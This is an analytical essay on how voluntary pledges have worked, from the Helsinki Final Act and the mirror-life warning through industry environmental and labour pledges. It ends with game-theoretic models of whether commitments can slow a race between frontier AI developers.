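In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European country signed the Final Act of a conference on security in Helsinki. They deliberately did not make it a treaty. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return Western governments asked for promises on human rights and contact between people. The text also affirmed that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs. In a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, LeBlanc (2002) notes that most people at the time assumed this principle would prevail if it conflicted with human rights.

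Two further provisions proved important. Each government promised to publish the text and make it widely known, so Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The governments also agreed to meet again to discuss how they had carried it out.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet violations of the Final Act. They collected reports of political arrests, abuse of psychiatry and refusals to let people emigrate, and sent them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which cited the Final Act and the two UN treaties on human rights. They could present themselves as citizens asking the government to keep its word, which was less dangerous than calling for its overthrow.

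The follow-up meetings gave these reports an audience. In Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, the American delegation raised individual cases despite Soviet complaints about interference. The closing document did not mention human rights, but the governments agreed to meet again in Madrid, where more Western countries joined in the criticism. At the end of a third meeting, in Vienna in January 1989, every signatory accepted a procedure that let other states ask it about particular cases.

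In *The Helsinki Effect*, the political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) argues that this process helped to end communist rule. In his view, the Final Act changed the agenda between East and West and gave the opposition a common platform to organise around. The mechanism resembles that of the British acid-rain campaign, except that activists in Eastern Europe could not vote their government out, but foreign governments that controlled trade and credit could take up their complaints.

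Giving the Final Act so much credit is open to serious objections. Soviet dissidents were already organised before 1975, and since 1968 their underground bulletin had printed an article of the Universal Declaration on its front page. The Soviet authorities could suppress a group that cited Helsinki. They arrested Orlov in February 1977 and later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp, and by September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that it disbanded. Romania signed the same text as Poland but never developed a mass opposition like Poland's, which grew out of strikes over food prices and had the support of the Catholic Church. Above all, the communist governments fell in 1989 after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

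These objections count more against the claim that Helsinki brought down communism than against the claim that it affected politics at all. Without an agreed text and scheduled meetings, Western diplomats would probably not have spent years discussing individual Soviet prisoners. The Final Act probably also made repression more damaging to the governments that practised it and helped dissidents in different countries find one another. But Gorbachev's decisions and the failing Soviet economy explain much better than the Final Act why the system collapsed when it did.

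### The warning against mirror life

The most recent comparable case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but living things use only one form of each important type. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Field (2024), in *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic “mirror” bacteria*, reports fears that such bacteria could evade human immunity and disrupt ecosystems. The immune system recognises bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect a mirror version.

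On 12 December 2024 a group of scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report on these dangers. According to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, the scientists asked funders not to support the creation of mirror life and asked researchers to pause work towards it. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs.

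*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before they changed their minds, and that the group believes nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research that aims to create mirror life. The scientists have also set up a fund to organise further discussions, and bodies such as the Institut Pasteur in France and the US National Academies have held meetings or talks. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* reports that participants at the 2025 Asilomar conference could not agree on a general statement but broadly agreed that there should be red lines around mirror life and biological weapons.

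The scientists gave up something that was still far away, so this was less of a quick success than it looks. The field was small and poorly funded, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published the same day as the warning, estimated that mirror bacteria were decades away at the current pace. No company was about to lose a product. The private discussions before publication may also have achieved more than the warning itself, since they persuaded researchers in the field to sign it.

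Self-restraint will be harder to maintain as the technology gets cheaper. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and noted that laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. Some of the scientists behind the warning write in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to adopt lasting policies. Refusing grants cannot stop a hostile government or a wealthy individual who does not need one.

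### Why some of these texts had more effect than others

The cases differ in how many people had to change their behaviour, who paid for the activity, how easily others could notice a breach, and whether an organised group was ready to use the text.

| Case | Who had to act | Who controlled the money | Detecting a breach | Who could invoke the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | Mainly the NIH in the United States | Fairly easy, because scientists publish their methods | The NIH and university safety committees |
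| Russell-Einstein Manifesto | Three nuclear powers in 1955 | Their own governments | Easy for tests in the air, hard for warheads | Pugwash, although no government had signed |
| Universal Declaration | Every government | Governments | Easy in constitutions, often hard in prisons | Courts and campaigners in some countries |
| Helsinki Final Act | 35 governments | Governments, some of which wanted Western trade and credit | Possible once dissidents reported it | Dissident groups and Western diplomats |
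| Mirror life | Very few laboratories | A small number of funders | Hard if a laboratory works in secret | The scientists who wrote the warning |

A declaration can fail even when only a few actors need to follow it. Only three countries had nuclear weapons in 1955, but each funded its own and feared falling behind. American biologists depended on funding from an agency that was not competing with them, so each laboratory could expect its rivals to face the same rules.

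Governments restricted nuclear explosions in the atmosphere first, partly because breaches were easier to notice. Other countries could detect the fallout, and the 1963 treaty banned these explosions without needing inspectors. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so they left those tests out of the treaty.

The Final Act had many signatories and no funder who could punish them all, yet it had considerable influence because dissidents risked prison to use it. The Universal Declaration could have been used in the same way, but in many countries nobody could do so safely. An organised group can therefore partly make up for the lack of a funder with power over the signatories, though it works more slowly and its members sometimes suffer terribly.

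Today's frontier AI developers resemble the nuclear powers of 1955 more than the biologists of 1974. They are few, but they compete fiercely, raise most of their money privately and can train models without outsiders seeing them. But they have organised critics, such as the Midas Project, and employees who can quote a promise back to their managers. For those critics, the most useful parts of the Helsinki Final Act to copy are the duty to publish the text and the fixed dates on which signatories had to face questions about it.

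## What industry pledges achieved in other fields

Companies in other industries made joint pledges decades before AI developers did. Some of these pledges are much easier to assess, because governments required every large factory to report its pollution, whether or not its owner had signed a pledge. Researchers could therefore use the same data to compare signatories with other companies.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

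In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation suffered badly, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

The codes required companies to have certain programmes but not to achieve particular results. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could use less office paper and so meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

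A pledge like this is open to free riding, where a company gets the reputation or benefit of a joint promise without bearing its cost. If the public judges all chemical companies together, a company that spends nothing on cleaner plants still benefits when its competitors clean up theirs. Membership may also help it after an accident, as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions from a compulsory federal register by the toxicity of each chemical, then compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. From 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled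 for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its effect.

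Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, about as much as the industry normally cuts in four years. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies, they used facts such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This works only if earlier membership was not linked to pollution in some other way, which is hard to be sure of.

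Responsible Care seems to have done better at reducing accidents. Estimates for the same period range from under one to about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method.

The association later tried to fix the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and from 2005 it required outside certification. Critics had wanted something like this for years, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which covers 821 plants, reports no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is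 that the certifiers checked management systems. A factory may emit as much as before even if an auditor confirms that the company has a plan for reducing waste and holds meetings about it.

### How selection bias makes a pledge look effective

Selection bias arises when the companies that choose to sign already differ from the rest. Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant in the year a pledge begins. Five have been cutting their emissions by 10 tonnes a year and plan to continue. The other five have been cutting theirs by 2 tonnes a year. The first five sign because the pledge requires nothing beyond what they already plan to do, and it changes nobody's behaviour.

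Three years later, each signatory emits 70 tonnes and each of the others emits 94. The organisers can truthfully announce that signatories cut their emissions by 30 per cent and everyone else by only 6 per cent. A researcher with older records would see that signatories emitted 110 tonnes the year before the pledge and the others 102, so each group's emissions kept falling at the same rate as before the pledge.

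Now suppose the pledge does work a little, and signatories cut 12 tonnes a year instead of 10. After three years they emit 64 tonnes, 30 fewer than non-signatories, but only 6 of those 30 tonnes are due to the pledge.

A pledge can also look worse than it is because of which companies join. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, and a company might join because it expects trouble.

### The American 33/50 programme

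In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted national totals to fall by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies could set their own targets, and the EPA did not punish them for refusing or dropping out. It offered participants favourable publicity and certificates.

According to the EPA's *33/50 Program The Final Record* (1999), 1,294 companies joined the programme. They were 13 per cent of those eligible but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the releases. The country reached the goal of cutting releases by 50 per cent in 1994, a year early. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 per cent and other companies by 40 per cent.

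These figures overstate the programme's effect, partly because the baseline year was three years before it started. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 40 per cent of the reductions by then had happened before the programme existed, and that non-participants had made 26 per cent of them. The largest cuts were in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which an international treaty was already phasing out. The EPA replied that releases of the other targeted chemicals had also fallen by half.

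The EPA's totals allow a rough check for selection bias. The table converts them into average yearly reductions before and during the programme.

| Companies | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, mostly during it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year | +3.8 points |
| Non-participants | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year | +4.9 points |

Participants were cutting their releases three times as fast as other companies before anyone invited them to join. Both groups then sped up, the non-participants slightly more. Two years is a short baseline, and these totals include the ozone-damaging chemicals. Some non-participants may also have responded to the publicity. Still, very little of the gap between 64 and 40 per cent can safely count as an effect of the programme.

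More careful studies disagree. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) used records of which factories took part and found that those factories cut their releases significantly faster than others. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) looked at 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined. (The two Khannas are different economists.) Factories that made their own commitment did no better than those that left it to head office. A factory's own promise therefore added little, but the study can't show whether head office's promise had any effect, because every factory in the sample was covered by one.

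*Reality Check* (2007), edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, collects case studies of 33/50 and six energy or climate programmes in America, Europe and Japan. Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an extract from the book, gives estimated effects of between zero and 28 per cent. The 33/50 programme had by far the largest estimated effect, but the editors doubted it because one study that left out two ozone-damaging chemicals found that participants' emissions had risen. The energy programmes typically achieved about 5 per cent.

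One of the weakest results came from Germany, where industry associations promised in 1995 to use less fuel. They met most of their commitments by 2000, five years early. But the cement industry, the only one with good enough historical data, had improved its efficiency at about the same rate for the previous two decades. Denmark's programme offered stronger financial incentives. Companies that used a lot of energy got back nearly all of a new carbon tax if they agreed to energy audits and carried out the measures that paid for themselves quickly enough, and they had to repay the rebate if they didn't. Even so, researchers estimated savings of only 2 to 8 per cent.

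Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, conclude that voluntary programmes probably reduce pollution by no more than 5 per cent compared with a credible baseline. They consider this worth having where a law would take years or lacks political support, but not where governments want a dramatic change. Stronger incentives did more to attract companies than to increase the amount each company cut.

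Programmes that ask more of companies may struggle to attract them. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash predict that few companies will join any of the EPA's voluntary programmes except the most inconsequential ones, because the agency has little to offer in return. But Nicole Darnall, who pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes with Stephen Sides, thinks weak goals help explain the disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Some companies outside the programmes may have set themselves tougher targets.

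### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 it had said that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

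The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatory companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said that their board of directors had not approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita then read the governance documents of more than 100 signatories. Many had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but the updates generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most of the guidelines still put shareholders first. When shareholders formally asked how the companies would carry out the statement, most companies replied that it required no change.

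Defenders of the statement reasonably object to judging companies' conduct by their governance documents. American company law, which is mostly Delaware's, limits how far directors can put other interests ahead of shareholders', and a company can raise wages without editing its guidelines. Some defenders add that the statement described what good companies already did. If so, signing it did not require those companies to change.

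Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal looked at conduct instead and found that signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in the same industries. As with Responsible Care, companies with worse records may have had more reason to sign, so the comparison doesn't show that signing made companies behave worse.

### The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

In 1977, Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, published a code for American companies in South Africa. He asked them to desegregate their workplaces, pay black and white employees equally for equal work, train and promote black employees, and improve their lives outside work. Twelve companies signed at first, and well over 100 eventually did.

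Unlike the Business Roundtable, Sullivan had the signatories graded. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little sent them an annual questionnaire and rated each as making good progress, making some progress or needing to do more. American universities and pension funds used the grades to decide which shares to keep, so a company with a poor grade could lose investors. In 1986 Congress required American employers of more than 25 people in South Africa to follow a similar code.

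Signatories reported desegregated canteens and spent substantial sums on schools and housing. But the grades relied largely on the companies' own answers, and no good comparison exists with similar employers that did not sign. Critics such as the researcher Elizabeth Schmidt argued as early as 1980 that the code gave companies a respectable reason to stay in South Africa. American companies also employed only a tiny share of black South African workers, and workplace reforms could not give those workers the vote.

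Sullivan came to agree that this was not enough. He extended the code in 1984 to require companies to oppose apartheid laws, and in 1985 he gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid. In June 1987, with apartheid still in place, he abandoned the principles and called on American companies to leave the country. He had set a public deadline for judging his own code and kept to it, which conveners rarely do. The code appears to have improved some workplaces, but Sullivan had hoped it would help end apartheid.

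### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, sponsored by the United Nations, began in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Membership grew to more than 140 banks.

Republican politicians in the United States opposed the alliance almost from the start. In 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from six large banks, and Republicans in Congress argued that competitors who agreed on climate targets might be breaking competition law. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Large Canadian banks soon followed. The remaining members loosened their rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

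The timing suggests that American politics caused the first departures, though some banks may have already wanted to leave. Leaving was easy because no customer or employee could force them to stay, and several banks said they would keep their own climate targets.

It isn't clear that closing the alliance did much harm to the climate. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks with the most exposure to polluting industries were more likely to make climate commitments, and their environmental ratings improved when they did. Banks that made commitments reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments reduced it about as much. Companies that borrowed from the committed banks were no more likely to set climate targets.

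### Factory safety in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Outside auditors had inspected at least two of the factories for European buyers but had not checked whether the building was sound.

Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a contract, so it went further than a declaration of principles, but companies were free to refuse it. Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings with a schedule of repairs. Brands had to ensure factories could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them. Trade unions held half the votes on the committee that ran the Accord, and could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration. A court in the brand's home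 country could then enforce the arbitrators' decision.

Walmart and Gap refused to sign, and Gap objected specifically to the legal liability. That July, they and other companies, mostly North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories and published the results, but unions were not parties to it and could not take its members to arbitration.

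| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Who ran it | Brands and unions in equal numbers | A board of company representatives and outsiders |
| Who could enforce it | Unions, through arbitration and then the courts | The companies themselves |
| Repairs reported | About 85% of the hazards first found, by mid-2018 | 93% of required repairs in active factories, by the end of 2018 |

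In 2016, unions used the Accord's arbitration clause to bring cases in The Hague against two brands for failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. No AI developer has signed a joint pledge that gives outsiders a comparable right.

However, the Alliance reported a similar share of repairs without giving unions this right. The two percentages are not strictly comparable. The Alliance's figure excludes factories it had cut off, and several hundred factories supplied companies in both groups, so a repair made for the Accord would also have counted as a success for the Alliance. The Alliance may also have worked harder because the Accord made it look weak by comparison. But its results make it much harder to argue that arbitration explains the Accord's success.

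There is also unusually good evidence that the Alliance had some effect. The economist Laura Boudreau studied 84 of its suppliers and randomly chose which ones the Alliance would press first to set up the safety committees that Bangladeshi law required. Those factories complied better than the others and made small improvements in safety, without cutting wages or jobs. Because the choice was random, selection bias cannot explain the difference.

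Both programmes missed problems outside the scope of their inspections. In July 2017, a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory the Accord had inspected. The Accord had not covered boilers but began to include them afterwards.

### Whether voluntary action weakens support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Some participants learned that companies were already taking voluntary steps to protect the environment. Fairly modest steps made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation.

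Pledges did the most to prevent legislation when every company in an industry took part. This is awkward for conveners, who usually want as many signatories as possible. The case for a law is clearer when an important company hasn't signed, so a weak pledge that everyone signs may do the most to stop one.

These were responses to short descriptions, whereas legislators deciding on a real bill also hear from lobbyists, campaigners and journalists. Less support for a law isn't always a loss, since voluntary steps may achieve enough at lower cost. Still, these responses are better evidence than the history of any single stalled bill, because the researchers could compare people who knew about the voluntary action with similar people who did not.

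### What the more effective pledges had in common

Andrew King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. The American nuclear power industry fits this description. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it set up an institute to inspect its own plants. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

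The Bangladesh Accord had outside enforcement and impartial inspectors, who checked physical conditions, such as whether a factory had replaced a locked gate with a fire door. Responsible Care also had outside certifiers, but they checked procedures, and researchers could not find any resulting change in pollution. Outside checking therefore seems to help mainly when the checker looks at the result people care about and somebody will act on a bad report.

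It is fairly certain that pledges without penalties or outside checks tend to change little. Several teams have studied them with different methods and data, and even the more favourable estimates of energy programmes' effects are small. The 33/50 programme is the main possible exception, and researchers still disagree about it.

Which features make a pledge work is much less certain. The successes are few and are not a random sample. Both Bangladeshi programmes followed a disaster that had shamed the brands, and the Accord combined inspections, publication, money and arbitration, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The brands were also promising to change how other companies behaved. They could threaten to take their orders elsewhere, and factory owners paid for many of the repairs. An AI developer that promises to delay a model bears the cost itself, and its largest customers may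 be asking for the model sooner.

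## When a pledge changes the incentives to race

What a developer gains or loses by delaying a model depends partly on its competitors. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how two people with these views might still lead companies that race.

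### Two developers and one promise

Suppose two equally matched developers must each choose either to race or to be careful, testing each model fully before building the next. The table shows what each choice is worth to a developer, say in billions of pounds, after allowing for the chance of a disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

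Both developers would rather be careful together than race each other. The zero reflects the risk of losing ground to a less cautious competitor, a risk the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. Whether a pledge can help depends on what a developer gets by racing while its rival is careful (the bottom-left number).

If racing against a careful rival is worth 3, a developer that puts the chance of a careful rival at p can expect 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Being careful is at least as good as racing once p reaches 2/3. At 60 per cent, the developer will race (2.6 against 2.4), and its rival may do so for the same reason, although neither wants a race. A pledge that raises each developer's confidence to 70 per cent leads both to be careful (2.8 against 2.7 for racing). No penalty is needed, because a developer that expects its rival to be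 careful has nothing to gain by racing.

If racing against a careful rival is worth 5, a pledge alone won't prevent a race, because racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will keep the promise does better by breaking its own, and the rival knows this. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the easier version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

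Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same kind of table to identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table: a larger benefit from mutual care, a smaller loss for a careful developer whose rival races, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everybody races. Conveners can try to change all five. If governments bought enough from careful developers to turn the 0 into a 1, a developer in the easier game would need only a 50 per cent chance of a careful rival to justify being careful.

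Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. They also point out that treating the race as a single decision makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks its word can expect others to retaliate.

### Adding a penalty

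Suppose that a developer caught racing faces a penalty F, and that inspectors catch a racer with probability q, so the average penalty for racing is qF. In the harder game, once qF exceeds 1, the payoff from racing against a careful rival falls below 4. A developer that is sure its rival will be careful then prefers to be careful too, so trust can be enough to prevent a race. Once qF exceeds 2, the payoff from racing against another racer falls below 0, and being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. With F = 4, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of racers to pass the first threshold and more than half to pass the second.

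Between these points, better detection reduces how much each developer needs to trust its rival. If inspectors catch three racers in eight, the expected penalty is 1.5, and a developer only needs to believe that its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to be careful.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a careful developer. If they do so a tenth of the time, a careful developer loses 0.4 on average too. A detection rate of 1/2 then deters racing only as much as a rate of 2/5 would without false accusations.

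Someone also has to be able to impose the penalty, which might be the loss of a government contract or an arbitrator's award like those available to unions under the Bangladesh Accord.

### Six signatories

If six signatories each keep their word with probability 0.9, independently of one another, a company that intends to be careful can expect all five others to do so with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That is below the 2/3 it needs in the easier game. Reliability that would be more than enough for a promise between two companies is therefore too low for six, if a single racer is enough to spoil the result. To reach 2/3, each of the other five would have to be about 92 per cent reliable.

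The assumptions are harsh, since a small company racing far behind the leaders may not spoil the pledge. Companies also watch each other, so they are likely to keep their promises together or break them together. This raises the probability that all six keep their promises above 0.53, but it also raises the probability that several break them at once.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

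*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how openness affects safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

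The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which skill varies between 0 and 2. The percentages are the chance of a disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger here because teams that learn they are level cut precautions to get ahead. If this were generally true, a pledge to publish capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

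The result relies on two strong assumptions, that even the smallest lead guarantees a win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when capabilities are revealed, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

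Knowing whether a rival has kept a promise is different from knowing how good its model is. An inspector could confirm that a company completed 30 days of tests without telling competitors how well the model did. Drafters who worry about Armstrong's result can ask for that kind of evidence.

### Punishing only those who promised

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Safe development costs more and takes longer. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to develop safely, but the promise stands only if both agree. A developer that promises and then cuts corners is slowed down as a punishment, while one that refused to promise is not punished.

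In the model, when careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, each developer's interests conflict with society's if cutting corners has a 33 to 78 per cent chance of ending in disaster. In the lower part of this range, the most successful strategy was to promise to develop safely, keep the promise, punish those who broke theirs, and cut corners when competing with anyone who refused to sign. Below 33 per cent, fast development is good for society in the model. In that range, punishing every risk-taker held back useful work, while voluntary promises left developers free to refuse openly.

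Weak punishment spoiled this. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cut corners anyway.

The model is also less suited to catastrophic risks than to ordinary product failures. It builds on an earlier version, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk. If a disaster would also ruin careful developers, a developer that openly refuses to sign still endangers everyone who signed, and leaving it alone is much harder to defend.

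### Models with a shared disaster

Several models from 2026 assume that a disaster would hit every developer, which gives each a selfish reason for restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies push ahead until they stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then find it best to stop too. If they take too long to find out, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

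Faster detection does not always help. When trust is moderate, it can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. They return to stopping immediately only if detection becomes even faster. The paper also assumes that stopping is irreversible, whereas a real company could restart its training run a week later.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which companies can pause and restart development. The danger begins when the most capable AI system gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a steady rate. The companies race if the danger is low, but slow to the pace of safety knowledge out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, and the companies' expectations decide which one they settle into, so a believable pledge could make the most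 difference there. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The companies in the model care only about profit, and any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that a pledge by one company is much weaker than a common rule. In its model, three companies progress from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race. A common rule would extend it to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would leave the probability at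 54 per cent, because the companies would still race. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow any company down.

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The difference in effect between one company's restraint and a common rule is more believable than any of the numbers.

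Models with two identical players also leave out other entrants and differences between the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two players and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may join the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. If both fear losing control of AI enough, both pause without needing any assurance. If they fear it less, they may want a mutual pause but distrust each other, as in the easier game. In another situation, the leader pauses and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. A promise from the leader would not stop the laggard, which would need to expect a penalty for racing or a share of the benefits if it paused.

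That paper assumes that a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants in a simplified race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more, but it exposed the person choosing it to a growing risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers attribute unsafe choices not only to a taste for risk but also to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The main findings are exploratory, and participants had much less at stake than a chief executive would, but the results suggest that reassurance about a rival could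 change some decisions.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argue that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. People who believe they are in a race have more reason to cut corners and less reason to talk to the other side. The *ai race* entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, makes a similar point about leaders who speak as if the winner will take everything. It adds that publicising Armstrong's result could do harm by encouraging secrecy between teams that need to trust each other.

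*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states face a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Askell and colleagues warn that their own simplifying assumption that companies care only about profit can become true if people act on it.

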